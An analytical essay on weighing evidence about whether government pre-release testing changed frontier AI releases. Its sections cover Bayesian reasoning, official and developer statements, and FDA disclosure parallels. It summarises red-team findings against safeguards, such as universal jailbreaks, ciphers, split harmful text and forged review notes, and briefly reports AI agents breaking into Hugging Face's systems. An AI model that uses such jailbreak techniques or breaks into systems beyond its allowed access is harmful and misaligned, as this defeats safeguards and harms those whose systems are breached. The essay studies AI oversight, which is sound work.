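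The explanations on the list must exclude one another, but each may contain several causes. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, uses the example of an engine failing because of a dirty spark plug, a blocked fuel line or a combination of the two. Likewise, "the government's report was enough by itself" and "the report mattered only because the company's own tests pointed the same way" are separate explanations, though both include the report.

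### What silence is worth

By the same numbers, the probability should fall from 0.30 to about 0.26 if the developer publishes no specific account. The developer says nothing specific in 80% of the real cases and 98% of the others, or about 240 of the 300 releases and 686 of the 700. Those 240 releases are cases of *quiet influence*, meaning real influence that nobody made public, and they make up about a quarter of all the silent ones. If the official has already made the general claim, the developer's silence lowers the probability from 0.36 to 0.31, close to the original 0.30.

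Missing evidence counts for more when a search would normally have found it. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for evaluators in British higher education, borrows an illustration from Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel: someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has good evidence that the pocket is empty. Outsiders can't search confidential testing in this way, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that the testing changed nothing. Disclosure rules could make it stronger. If developers had to disclose when testing changed a release, and did so in 90% of real cases, silence would lower the probability of such a change from 0.30 to 0.04.

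How much silence should count also depends on who is silent. The officials in the worked case claim credit 90% of the time when testing influenced a release and 70% of the time when it didn't. If they make no claim this time, the probability that testing influenced the release falls to about 0.13, a much larger change than the rise a claim would have caused.

Several people may stay silent for the same reason, such as a confidentiality agreement that binds them all, and their silence should then count only once. If ten people bound by one agreement decline to comment on a test, and an investigator multiplies the odds by the silence ratio of 0.80 / 0.98 ten times, the probability falls to 0.05, which is too low.

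### Counting the same source twice

Several reports from one source should count as one piece of evidence. Suppose an official briefs five newspapers, and each prints that government testing made the model safer. An investigator who treats the articles as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 9/7 five times and reaches a probability of 0.60. The correct figure is still 0.36, because all five articles rely on the same official. The error is worse with strong evidence. If the official repeats the developer's dated account, and the investigator counts the repetition as a second account with a ratio of 10, the probability rises from 0.85 to 0.98.

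How much a second report should count depends on how much more probable it is, *given that the first exists*, if the influence was real than if it was not. If a newspaper would print the briefing in either case, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A useful second source is one that could have contradicted the first, which might be the testers' own dated report or a software record showing when the developer changed the safeguard.

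People with different job titles are not necessarily independent sources. In the Chilean case, a finance ministry official and the former president both credited the appeal over inequality. Fairfield and Charman counted their statements as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 10, since the two would have discussed the matter and come to share a view. The researchers also recorded the evidence as "this person said this", not as the fact the person asserted. If the government testing made no difference, an official who credits it is mistaken or lying, so it makes no sense to assign the official a fixed reliability before considering the explanations.

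Weak clues can add up if they really are independent, as Bennett notes. Four clues, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, would raise a probability of 0.30 to 0.87. They help most if they bear on different rival explanations, because once one explanation is already very unlikely, more evidence against it changes little.

### Choosing the rivals too late

An investigator should write down the possible explanations before weighing the evidence. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the claim until it fits. For example, someone trying to show that testing delayed a launch may learn that the launch happened on schedule, and conclude that the testing must have changed the safeguards instead. That may be true, but the evidence that suggested the new claim cannot also serve as an independent test of it. TASO advises that the more an investigator modifies a hypothesis, the more important it is to derive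 new predictions from it and check them.

The same standard applies to sceptics, who can always suppose that the developer's staff found the same flaw on the same day and told nobody. This explanation is designed to fit every public fact, so it should start with a low probability unless there is some reason to believe it.

Sometimes an investigator discovers a serious rival explanation late. Someone who had considered only CAISI and Anthropic's own staff, for example, could have learned of Amazon's report afterwards. Fairfield and Charman say the investigator must then start again, with new starting probabilities for every explanation. Each piece of evidence must also be reassessed against the new explanation, so slightly lowering the probability of the favourite to make room is not enough.

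### A plausible mechanism is not proof

Government testers have expert staff, early access and direct contact with the developer, so their work could plausibly improve a safeguard. This is a reason not to start at a probability near zero, but it cannot show that testing improved a safeguard in a particular case.

The claim that testing changed a release depends on four links: the testers found the flaw, their report reached the decision-makers before the decision, the decision-makers acted on it, and they would not have made the change otherwise. If each link has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 0.41. Public statements usually support the first link but give little evidence about whether the change would have happened anyway. Even specialists find it hard to judge individual causal links within a proposed mechanism, and *Process Tracing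 and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (2026) treats this as a problem that practitioners of process tracing still face.

### Should anyone put numbers on this?

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are guesses. Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. A physicist can derive the probability of a reading from a theory and a description of the instrument, but nobody has a comparable procedure for interviews and press statements. Precise figures may only hide how vague the estimates are. Giving a range, such as 1% to 10%, still requires guessing where the range begins and ends.

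The usual reply is that anyone who calls evidence "strong" has already made such a guess without stating it. Jacobs (2022), in *Leaning In to Analytic Explicitness*, argues that numbers expose the premises to criticism, though they do not guarantee agreement or a correct answer. In the worked case, two people who end at 0.85 and 0.52 can discover that they disagree only about how often developers would publish an embarrassing but untrue account, and then look for evidence on that question.

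Zaks (2020) criticized the method more harshly in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, arguing that as it stood it introduced more bias than it corrected. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that such doubts rested partly on misunderstandings, for instance about what it means for explanations to exclude one another. Critics also expected the workload to grow rapidly with the number of rival explanations. Bennett answers that an investigator can compare every explanation with a single reference explanation, so each new rival adds only one comparison per piece of evidence.

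Even so, this kind of analysis takes a lot of work. Fairfield and Charman's full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They also found that a day or two of intensive training was not enough, and that students' reasoning might get worse before it improved. Small errors in the ratios also compound. If the four independent clues with a ratio of 2 really had a ratio of 1.3, the final probability would be 0.55 instead of 0.87. Bennett says that nobody has ever recommended a formal write-up of every piece of evidence in a case. For a disputed AI release, it is reasonable to put numbers on the one or two items that matter most to the conclusion, try several values for each, and describe the rest in words.

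Bouchat raises a further problem in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022), a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book of the same name. The book tends to favour equal starting probabilities, which amounts to claiming ignorance even when the investigator knows a good deal. An investigator of government testing knows at least that developers run large testing programmes of their own, and so should not start at one half merely because there are two possible answers.

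Bouchat also points out that a rule for updating beliefs does not improve bad data. This is a serious difficulty here because developers and governments choose almost everything the public sees. Readers can partly correct for that selection by estimating how often a developer would have published a similar success if the testing had changed nothing. If the developer would have done so just as often as if the testing had changed the release, the likelihood ratio is 1, and more statements of the same kind will not help.

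## Weighing what officials say

Officials usually describe the whole programme when they talk about confidential testing. A reader who wants to know whether testing changed a particular release has to ask what the official knew and why they made the claim.

A tester can report firsthand that an attack worked and then failed a few days later, while a minister has more likely read a briefing. Both the tester and the minister may not have seen the developer's reply or internal list of known flaws, and without these they cannot tell whether the developer was about to fix the problem anyway. A statement deserves more weight if it names a model and a change, because the developer then has a specific claim to contradict.

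A speaker's incentives depend on the penalty for misleading the audience and on what the speaker's institution gains if people believe the claim. Under the Ministerial Code, a British minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign, and in the United States it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to Congress. A press release or a social media post carries much less risk. But these penalties only deter claims that someone could show to be false, so a minister who tells Parliament that testing makes models safer risks almost nothing.

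### British claims of influence

In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said, without naming any models, that the government was working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". The remark appeared in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release about UK AISI's first report on trends in AI. "Widely used" is a looser standard than "released", since a developer could meet it by fixing a model a week after launch.

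The press release did include one measurement, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The government mentioned the institute's work with companies alongside this improvement in safeguards, but developers were also strengthening safeguards on their own, and the figure does not show how much of the increase came from the institute's work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) went further and claimed that the work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but it gave no example of such a decision.

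Adam Beaumont, then director of UK AISI, was slightly more specific. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), he reported that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks. He listed this as an achievement in finding and helping to fix flaws, but he gave a count only for the flaws found, not for the fixes. He had joined a few months earlier, so he must have learned of much of the year's work from colleagues.

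The most specific claim came in a written answer to Parliament on 27 March 2026. Narayan wrote that UK AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. But Narayan didn't name the models, give an exact number or dates, or say whether the companies already knew of the flaws.

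A month later, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan wrote that the institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". An answer in the Lords, also on Parallel Parliament, contains the identical sentence, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The April answer also gave the number of models tested as "over 30". Narayan had given the same figure in October 2025, but had not claimed then that testing had changed any of the models. The unchanged figure suggests that officials were reusing prepared text.

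Ministers have been less forthcoming when asked about particular models. In January 2026 Narayan declined to tell a parliamentarian whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He cited commercial and security sensitivities and refused to give a "running commentary". On 5 March he gave the same reply to a question about the institute's assessment of xAI's Grok. Three weeks later he credited OpenAI and Anthropic by name with fixing flaws. He may have named them because both companies had already published accounts of their work with the institute. Even so, the public is more likely to hear about a success than about a warning that a developer ignored.

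Those published accounts also make official confirmation less informative. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the collaboration in September 2025, UK AISI welcomed their posts and referred readers to them for the details. A minister who later mentions the same fixes may only be repeating what the companies said, which would not be independent confirmation.

### When a success story would have helped

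Ministers have the most reason to cite a release that testing changed when someone argues that voluntary testing has failed. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 16 June 2026 a peer told the Lords that UK AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed the testing and did not dispute the rest. The minister cited no change to the models, but said that the government had advised British companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. That advice may be a valuable result of early access, but it is not a change to the release.

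Narayan faced a similar challenge at a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, said UK AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the testing period was too short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models. He said it had tested all the recent "core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and offered the committee further detail. He also conceded, "We cannot stop those models". He had written of "tangible changes" ten weeks earlier, but at the hearing he named no model that testing had changed.

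Anneliese Dodds, another MP, said that the institute's analysis before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that many of those cases were illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

These omissions are weak evidence against the claim that testing changed the releases. Suppose that ministers who know of a changed release would mention it in only 30% of such exchanges, because confidentiality usually prevents them, and that ministers never invent one. If a minister mentions no change, a starting probability of 0.30 that testing changed the release falls to about 0.23.

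*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) also quotes the Cabinet Office's September statement that the institute works with companies "to make models safer". This statement is even weaker evidence about a release, because the government could have said it whatever had happened with any earlier model.

### What official testimony can establish alone

If a minister tells Parliament that UK AISI tested Fable 5 before launch, that is good evidence that it did, because the minister can easily check and Anthropic could expose a false claim. Testimony from officials who saw the reports can likewise show that testers found flaws and passed them on, but not, by itself, that the developer would otherwise have released a different product. That depends on the company's internal plans and test results.

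General testimony is still useful for setting a starting probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Narayan's March answer is true and that 10 of 30 tested models had at least one government finding fixed before release. Without other information about a tested model, the chance that it was one of the ten is one in three. If the developer would have fixed the flaws in time anyway in half of those ten cases, the chance that testing changed the released model is one in six. An investigator who uses the answer to set the starting probability should not count it again as evidence about the same model.

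A much stronger statement would be: "We reported this jailbreak on 12 May, the company told us it had not known of it, and on 20 May it postponed the launch by a week." The official could vouch for the date of the report and what the company said. Confirming that the company's staff had not known would still require evidence from the company's records.

### "Approve" and "does not approve"

In the summer of 2026, two statements by US officials seemed to contradict each other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", after his department had put the model under export controls. Less than three weeks later, a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*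 dates Lutnick's post to 30 June, while an article from TheStreet, which the Miami Herald carried as *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), gives 1 July. The CNBC report also appears on ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

| | Lutnick | White House official |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A post on X under his own name | An unnamed comment to CNBC, published 17 July |
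| Claim | The government worked to "analyze and approve" the model | Timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" |
| Subject | One model, already launched and then restricted | AI releases in general |
| Legal background | Export controls, which bind the company | The June executive order, which is voluntary |
| Likely gain | Credit for a careful review | Distance from a licensing system |

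Most of the contradiction disappears because the statements are about different things. The Commerce Department had required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5, so it had something to approve. The White House official was describing releases under an order that rules out mandatory licences. But "entirely" is too strong. Anthropic could not decide the scope of Fable 5's availability alone while the controls were in force, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The detailed framework under the order might have shown how much freedom developers had, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose it.

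Lutnick's word "approve" also doesn't show that test results led officials to lift the controls. TheStreet reported that CAISI had tested and approved Anthropic's new safeguards before the controls ended, but Fox Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. CAISI's view may have been decisive, or it may have supported an agreement that senior officials wanted for other reasons.

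Officials can have reasons to exaggerate their influence in one setting and deny it in another. A testing body that needs money benefits from a record of improving products. In January Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the body in law said it probably needed close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). But Kratsios described CAISI's role modestly that month, as "advanced metrology on model evaluation", or better measurement (Government Executive, 2026).

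A government that approves a model, on the other hand, may share the blame if the model causes harm, and has to explain what law gives it the power to approve releases. Approval also invites complaints about interference. In August, senators warned that a "black-box" government process could drive customers to Chinese models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The British government has a similar problem, since it wants credit for making models safer but does not want to answer for releases it cannot stop.

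A statement deserves more weight when it is awkward for the speaker's own side. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, made such a statement to a House committee on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's process. This supports the view that developers cooperate partly because of pressure, and it fits poorly with the White House's description of the process as voluntary.

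Kessler was less informative about testing. He told the committee that the controls on Fable 5 were based on "our evaluation" of the risks and not on a phone call. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments and cited CAISI. The published accounts of his testimony do not establish whether CAISI tested the reported weakness before the controls were imposed or what it found. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reported that Kessler also expected the government to set public rules for evaluating models, but those rules could not show what evidence the government had used in June.

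### What Congress and Parliament have asked

Members of Congress have asked more about CAISI's publications and leadership than about its influence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials in June after reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publication helps American researchers and exposes weaknesses in Chinese models, but he did not ask whether testing had changed an American model.

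Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, sent Lutnick four numbered questions on 13 August and asked for answers by 1 September. The letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), asked for the reasons behind:

- the removal of two CAISI directors
- the deletion of documents about its testing agreements
- the reported block on its assessments of models

The other questions were about Chinese models, including how the department would respond to security flaws in Kimi K3 and whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda. Full answers could explain why CAISI had become more secretive, but they would not show whether a finding had changed a model's release.

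In an earlier letter on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and evidentiary thresholds behind the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Those documents could show whether a government test result, Amazon's report or something else had led to the controls, but they would not cover the confidential testing before the launch.

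No one has to answer a letter from individual members of Congress. A journalist can only ask, request public records or find someone willing to leak. A congressional committee can subpoena witnesses and documents, including those of companies, take testimony under oath, and examine sensitive material in private. But the majority party normally controls subpoenas, and Khanna wrote as the senior Democrat on a committee with a Republican majority.

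British select committees can formally send for people, papers and records, but they rarely enforce that power and can do little to compel companies in California. They can struggle to get a meeting even with a British public body. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that a request to meet UK AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when Parliament would be in recess.

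Three days earlier another committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers' own testing before release was sufficiently robust (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The question bears on the baseline because, if the government thinks a developer's tests are poor, it is more plausible that the developer would have missed what the government found.

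A committee investigating a release would need the testers' dated report, the developer's reply, its list of the flaws it knew about by then, and the launch plan in place before the report arrived. Government testers should have the report and probably the reply. The list and the launch plan belong to the developer, so a committee that questions only officials is unlikely to learn what the developer would have done without the test.

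## Weighing what developers say

A developer has its own list of known flaws and its launch plan, so it could say with authority whether the testing changed a release. Because developers rarely say this much in public, it helps to grade each statement by how much it commits them to.

| Step | What the developer asserts | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government testers tested the model | The testers never had access to it |
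| 2 | The testers found something | Their report contains no such finding |
| 3 | The finding led to a named change | The change came before the finding, or never came |
| 4 | Without the test, the release would have been different | The developer already knew of the flaw and would have fixed it in time |

Most public statements stop at step 1 or 2. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, for example, lists UK AISI, CAISI and the private evaluator METR among the organisations that have tested its models, but doesn't name any findings. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra credited "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", which implies that some findings led to fixes but doesn't identify who made those findings.

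A detailed statement can still fail to get past step 2. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI also reported that CAISI's specialists saw a marginal increase in cyber skills over an earlier model, but it connected neither result to a change in the product. The company added protections against large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and wrote that capability tests had informed its safeguards. But its own tests and those of Irregular, a private security laboratory, had also shown that the model's cyber skills were improving, so OpenAI might have added the same protections without any government results.

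### The accounts of September 2025

The strongest public accounts date from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent when CAISI broke into it, and OpenAI fixed the two flaws within one business day. According to OpenAI, the flaws could also have let a skilled attacker impersonate the user on other websites the user was logged in to. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it got past those protections by combining the flaws with the hijacking attack.

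This account reaches step 3. It also tells us about the baseline, because OpenAI had launched the product with the flaws, so its own testing had either missed them or not led to a fix. The quick repair suggests that OpenAI had not known about them. The report is therefore probably why the fix happened when it did. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the flaws would otherwise have lasted.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI also used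 the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

These changes are specific enough for step 3, but OpenAI didn't count them or say which came before each launch. The baseline is also harder to judge than in the CAISI case because, VentureBeat reported, findings from OpenAI's outside biosafety researchers also led to fixes before ChatGPT Agent's launch. The institute's work probably made the safeguards better sooner, but OpenAI's account does not show that either product would have launched without those improvements. OpenAI came closest to step 4 with a general remark that external experts help it "spot issues we might otherwise miss".

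Anthropic had the two government bodies test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and preventing jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic described five kinds of weakness.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic reported doing |
|---|---|
| False notes, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the text, got past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
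| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguard system |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved its detection systems |
| Universal jailbreaks split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Improved its filters |
| An automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

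The first four rows reach step 3, although the word "improved" is vague. The last row reaches only step 2 because Anthropic had not yet reported a finished change. The restructuring is still the best evidence of influence, but Anthropic did not date it or the other fixes.

Anthropic also runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It wrote that these produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. If so, the bounties would have been less likely to find the more sophisticated jailbreaks that government testers found. But Anthropic also employs its own specialists, and it did not say what they had found.

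Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". Like the notice from UK AISI, it gave no details and referred readers to the companies' posts. Still, the two notices make it unlikely that the companies invented the findings, because both agencies knew what they had reported and could have objected.

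### System cards from 2026

A system card covers a particular release, so it can connect a finding to a launch more clearly than an account of a year's cooperation can, but its exact wording matters. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reported that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI wrote that it "subsequently" made several updates to its safeguards, which means the updates came after the jailbreak, but it did not say why it made them. Other outside testers were attacking the same safeguards, and their findings could have prompted some of the updates.

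OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closer to step 3. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI reported jailbreaks over several rounds and that it improved the system "in response to their findings". By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. OpenAI explicitly claims that government findings led to changes before a release, but again does not identify the changes. At launch, it also introduced a new type of classifier that monitors activity inside the model as it generates an answer, but did not attribute it to the institute.

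The same system card contains unusually good evidence about the baseline. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test despite the safeguards, and none after further work. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards from 3 June, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. Like UK AISI, they could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see the classifiers' decisions in real time. Such access had helped the institute find obscure flaws in 2025, but by 2026 it gave the institute no advantage over the private testers.

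Even so, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. This suggests that OpenAI's other testing had not made them hard to find, and that some would have remained at launch without the institute's testing. However, the private teams may have reported some of the same jailbreaks. The institute also expected further testing to turn up similar ones. If an attacker can find a substitute within hours, fixing the reported jailbreaks changed the released product but may not have made it much safer.

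OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. It attributed the delay to its own assessment that the model had reached a critical level of cyber capability, and to lessons from an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It did not mention a government finding, so anyone who credits government testing with the delay would need evidence that OpenAI's explanation is incomplete.

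Governments can also shape a safeguard without finding a flaw in a model awaiting release. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to develop a classifier for nuclear risks, and deployed it on Claude traffic. The partnership is good evidence that the government influenced Anthropic's safeguards, but it does not show that pre-release testing works.

### What a developer gains and risks

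A developer gains credibility with customers and politicians by saying that government experts have tested its model, and step 1 is enough to support that claim. Describing a flaw is riskier, but if the developer has already fixed it, doing so also shows that the company responds quickly. Developers therefore have good reason to publish findings they have fixed and leave out those they rejected or could not fix. Someone who reads only the published cases will overestimate how often findings lead to changes.

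Step 4 is the most awkward claim for a developer to make. Saying "Without the government, we would have released this flaw" amounts to admitting that the company's own tests were inadequate, and a plaintiff could quote that admission in court if a similar flaw later harms someone. Lawyers may therefore remove the statement that an outside investigator most needs, even when it is true.

Confidentiality makes omissions harder to interpret, because a developer that describes no findings may not be free to describe them. Government testers also cannot easily correct a selective account. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that developers can withdraw UK AISI's access at any time. An institute that publicly disputed a system card would therefore risk losing access to the next model.

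### Unflattering admissions and favourable verdicts

Developers' awkward admissions, like those of officials, deserve extra weight because the speaker has little reason to invent them, but that weight applies only to the fact admitted. In the GPT-5.5 system card, for example, OpenAI admitted that a configuration problem in the version it supplied had prevented UK AISI from verifying the final safeguards. The admission makes OpenAI look careless and comes with no success story, so it is strong evidence that the institute did not confirm the final fix. It also shows that OpenAI did not make such confirmation a condition of launch. It is not evidence that the earlier jailbreak caused the safeguard updates.

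The account of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is less damaging to OpenAI than it first appears. The flaws were embarrassing, but OpenAI could present them alongside a fix made within one business day and praise for its cooperation with the government. The account still deserves more weight than a general claim that testing made the product safer, because CAISI knew the details.

A favourable government verdict is weaker evidence when only the developer reports it. In a 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that, in UK AISI's view, the full moderation system had been "substantially strengthened" over the collaboration period. That would be true even if OpenAI's own staff had made most of the improvements. UK AISI directed readers to the post, so OpenAI probably did not misrepresent the institute's view. But the institute may have had criticisms that OpenAI left out.

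Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer quotes a favourable verdict in 60% of cases where the testers' overall view is favourable and, by picking the best sentence from the report, in 30% of cases where it is mixed. The quotation then has a likelihood ratio of only 2. Suppose also that the developer reports an unfavourable verdict in 20% of cases where the testers hold one and in 1% of cases where they do not. That report has a likelihood ratio of 20. By this reasoning, OpenAI's report that UK AISI expected testers to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 is more reliable than its report that UK AISI praised the safeguards of 2025.

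### What drug companies left out

Nobody has compared a large set of confidential AI test reports with what developers published about them, but researchers have done this for drugs. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For a long time the FDA treated these letters as confidential, so the public had to rely on the company's announcement.

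*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) examined all 61 applications that first received a non-approval letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers had access to the letters because they worked at the FDA. They divided each letter and company press release into separate statements, sorted these into seven broad subjects and 64 narrower ones, and checked which matched. For example, a letter that called a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured would contain three statements (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*).

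| What the FDA wrote | What the companies announced |
|---|---|
| 61 letters | No press release for 11, and a release that matched none of the FDA's statements for 13 |
| 687 statements | 93 matched (14%) |
| 191 statements about efficacy | 30 matched (16%) |
| 150 statements about safety | 22 matched (15%) |
| 32 letters calling for a new clinical trial | 19 had a matching statement (59%) |
| 7 letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 1 press release mentioned it |

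The 14% is the share of the FDA's statements that companies repeated. Gaffney's article wrongly described it as, roughly, the share of the companies' statements that were true. The study found large omissions, which are different from lies. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, made the same distinction in Craven (2026), *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, calling company statements possibly accurate but "unsurprisingly, selective". Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company released its letter.

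Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected that the study did not measure which of the 687 statements were important. They also noted that the study was written by employees of an agency that had long wanted to publish the letters. Both points are fair, though Karst and Torrente had taken a side too, urging companies not to give in to the agency's pressure. Companies may well have reported the main problem and skipped minor ones, which would explain why a demand for a new trial appeared far more often than the average statement. But that cannot easily excuse six companies that failed to mention a higher death rate.

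A later study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), found even less disclosure. It examined 103 letters in which the FDA refused to begin a full review because the application was incomplete. Companies disclosed 16 of the letters and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters. Private companies disclosed one of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This suggests that duties to investors lead companies to disclose bad news they would otherwise withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when they published their accounts of government testing in September 2025.

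These figures help estimate how much a developer's silence should count. The worked case assumed that developers publish a specific account in 20% of the cases where testing really changed a release. Companies disclosed at least one of the FDA's reasons for 11 of the 103 refuse-to-file letters (11%) and for 37 of the 61 complete response letters (61%). Silence would lower a starting probability of 0.30 only to 0.28 if AI developers disclosed at the first rate, but to 0.15 if they disclosed at the second. These results differ too much for either rate to be treated as a measurement of how AI developers behave.

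The FDA has since begun to publish the letters. In July 2025 it posted more than 200, all about drugs it had since approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). That September it released 89 previously unpublished letters and promised to publish new ones promptly. It suspended publication in April 2026 after an unnamed company challenged the practice, then posted 14 more letters in July (Fierce Biotech, 2026).

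A company risks more by leaving things out of its statement when the government's findings are also published. The law firm Debevoise warned drug companies in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors' lawyers may cite differences between a company's statement and the FDA's letter. When the FDA rejected a drug from Disc in February 2026, the company published the letter alongside its own announcement, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. An AI developer that describes a confidential government report is much less likely to face such a comparison.

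The comparison with drugs has limits. An FDA rejection keeps a product off the market, so the company often has to explain to investors why it can't sell the drug. An AI developer can receive a bad finding and still launch on schedule without having to explain the finding, which could make its disclosures even less complete. But it can also win praise for disclosing a flaw it has fixed, while a drug company has little to gain from publicizing a rejection.

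The FDA studies also measured only what companies left out, not how often a company credits a regulator for a change it would have made anyway.

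## Weighing leaks and anonymous reports

Officials and developers both choose what to publish about confidential testing, and a leak can reveal something that both left out. But leakers also choose what to disclose, and they face few consequences for being wrong while they stay anonymous. Readers can't question an anonymous source, so they have to judge the claim by what the reporter says about the source and by what happened afterwards.

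### Grading a leak

The source's closeness to the decision matters most. A manager who attended the meeting where the company moved a launch knows more about the reason than an engineer who heard the new date from a colleague. Reporters may describe both as "a person familiar with the matter", so the reader has to look for details that only a participant would know. The same source may also know some parts of the story better than others. A developer's employee may know exactly what the company did but have heard about the government's motives only from managers. An official who knows why the government made a request may not know what the company had planned before it.

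As with officials' statements, two sources count as independent only if they learned of the matter separately. Two employees who heard the same speech by their chief executive count as one source on whether what the executive said was true.

The source's interests matter too. Someone at a developer may want customers to blame the government for a delay, and an official may want the government to look firm. Admissions that hurt the source's own side deserve extra weight in leaks too, but they are hard to recognize because anonymity often hides which side the source is on.

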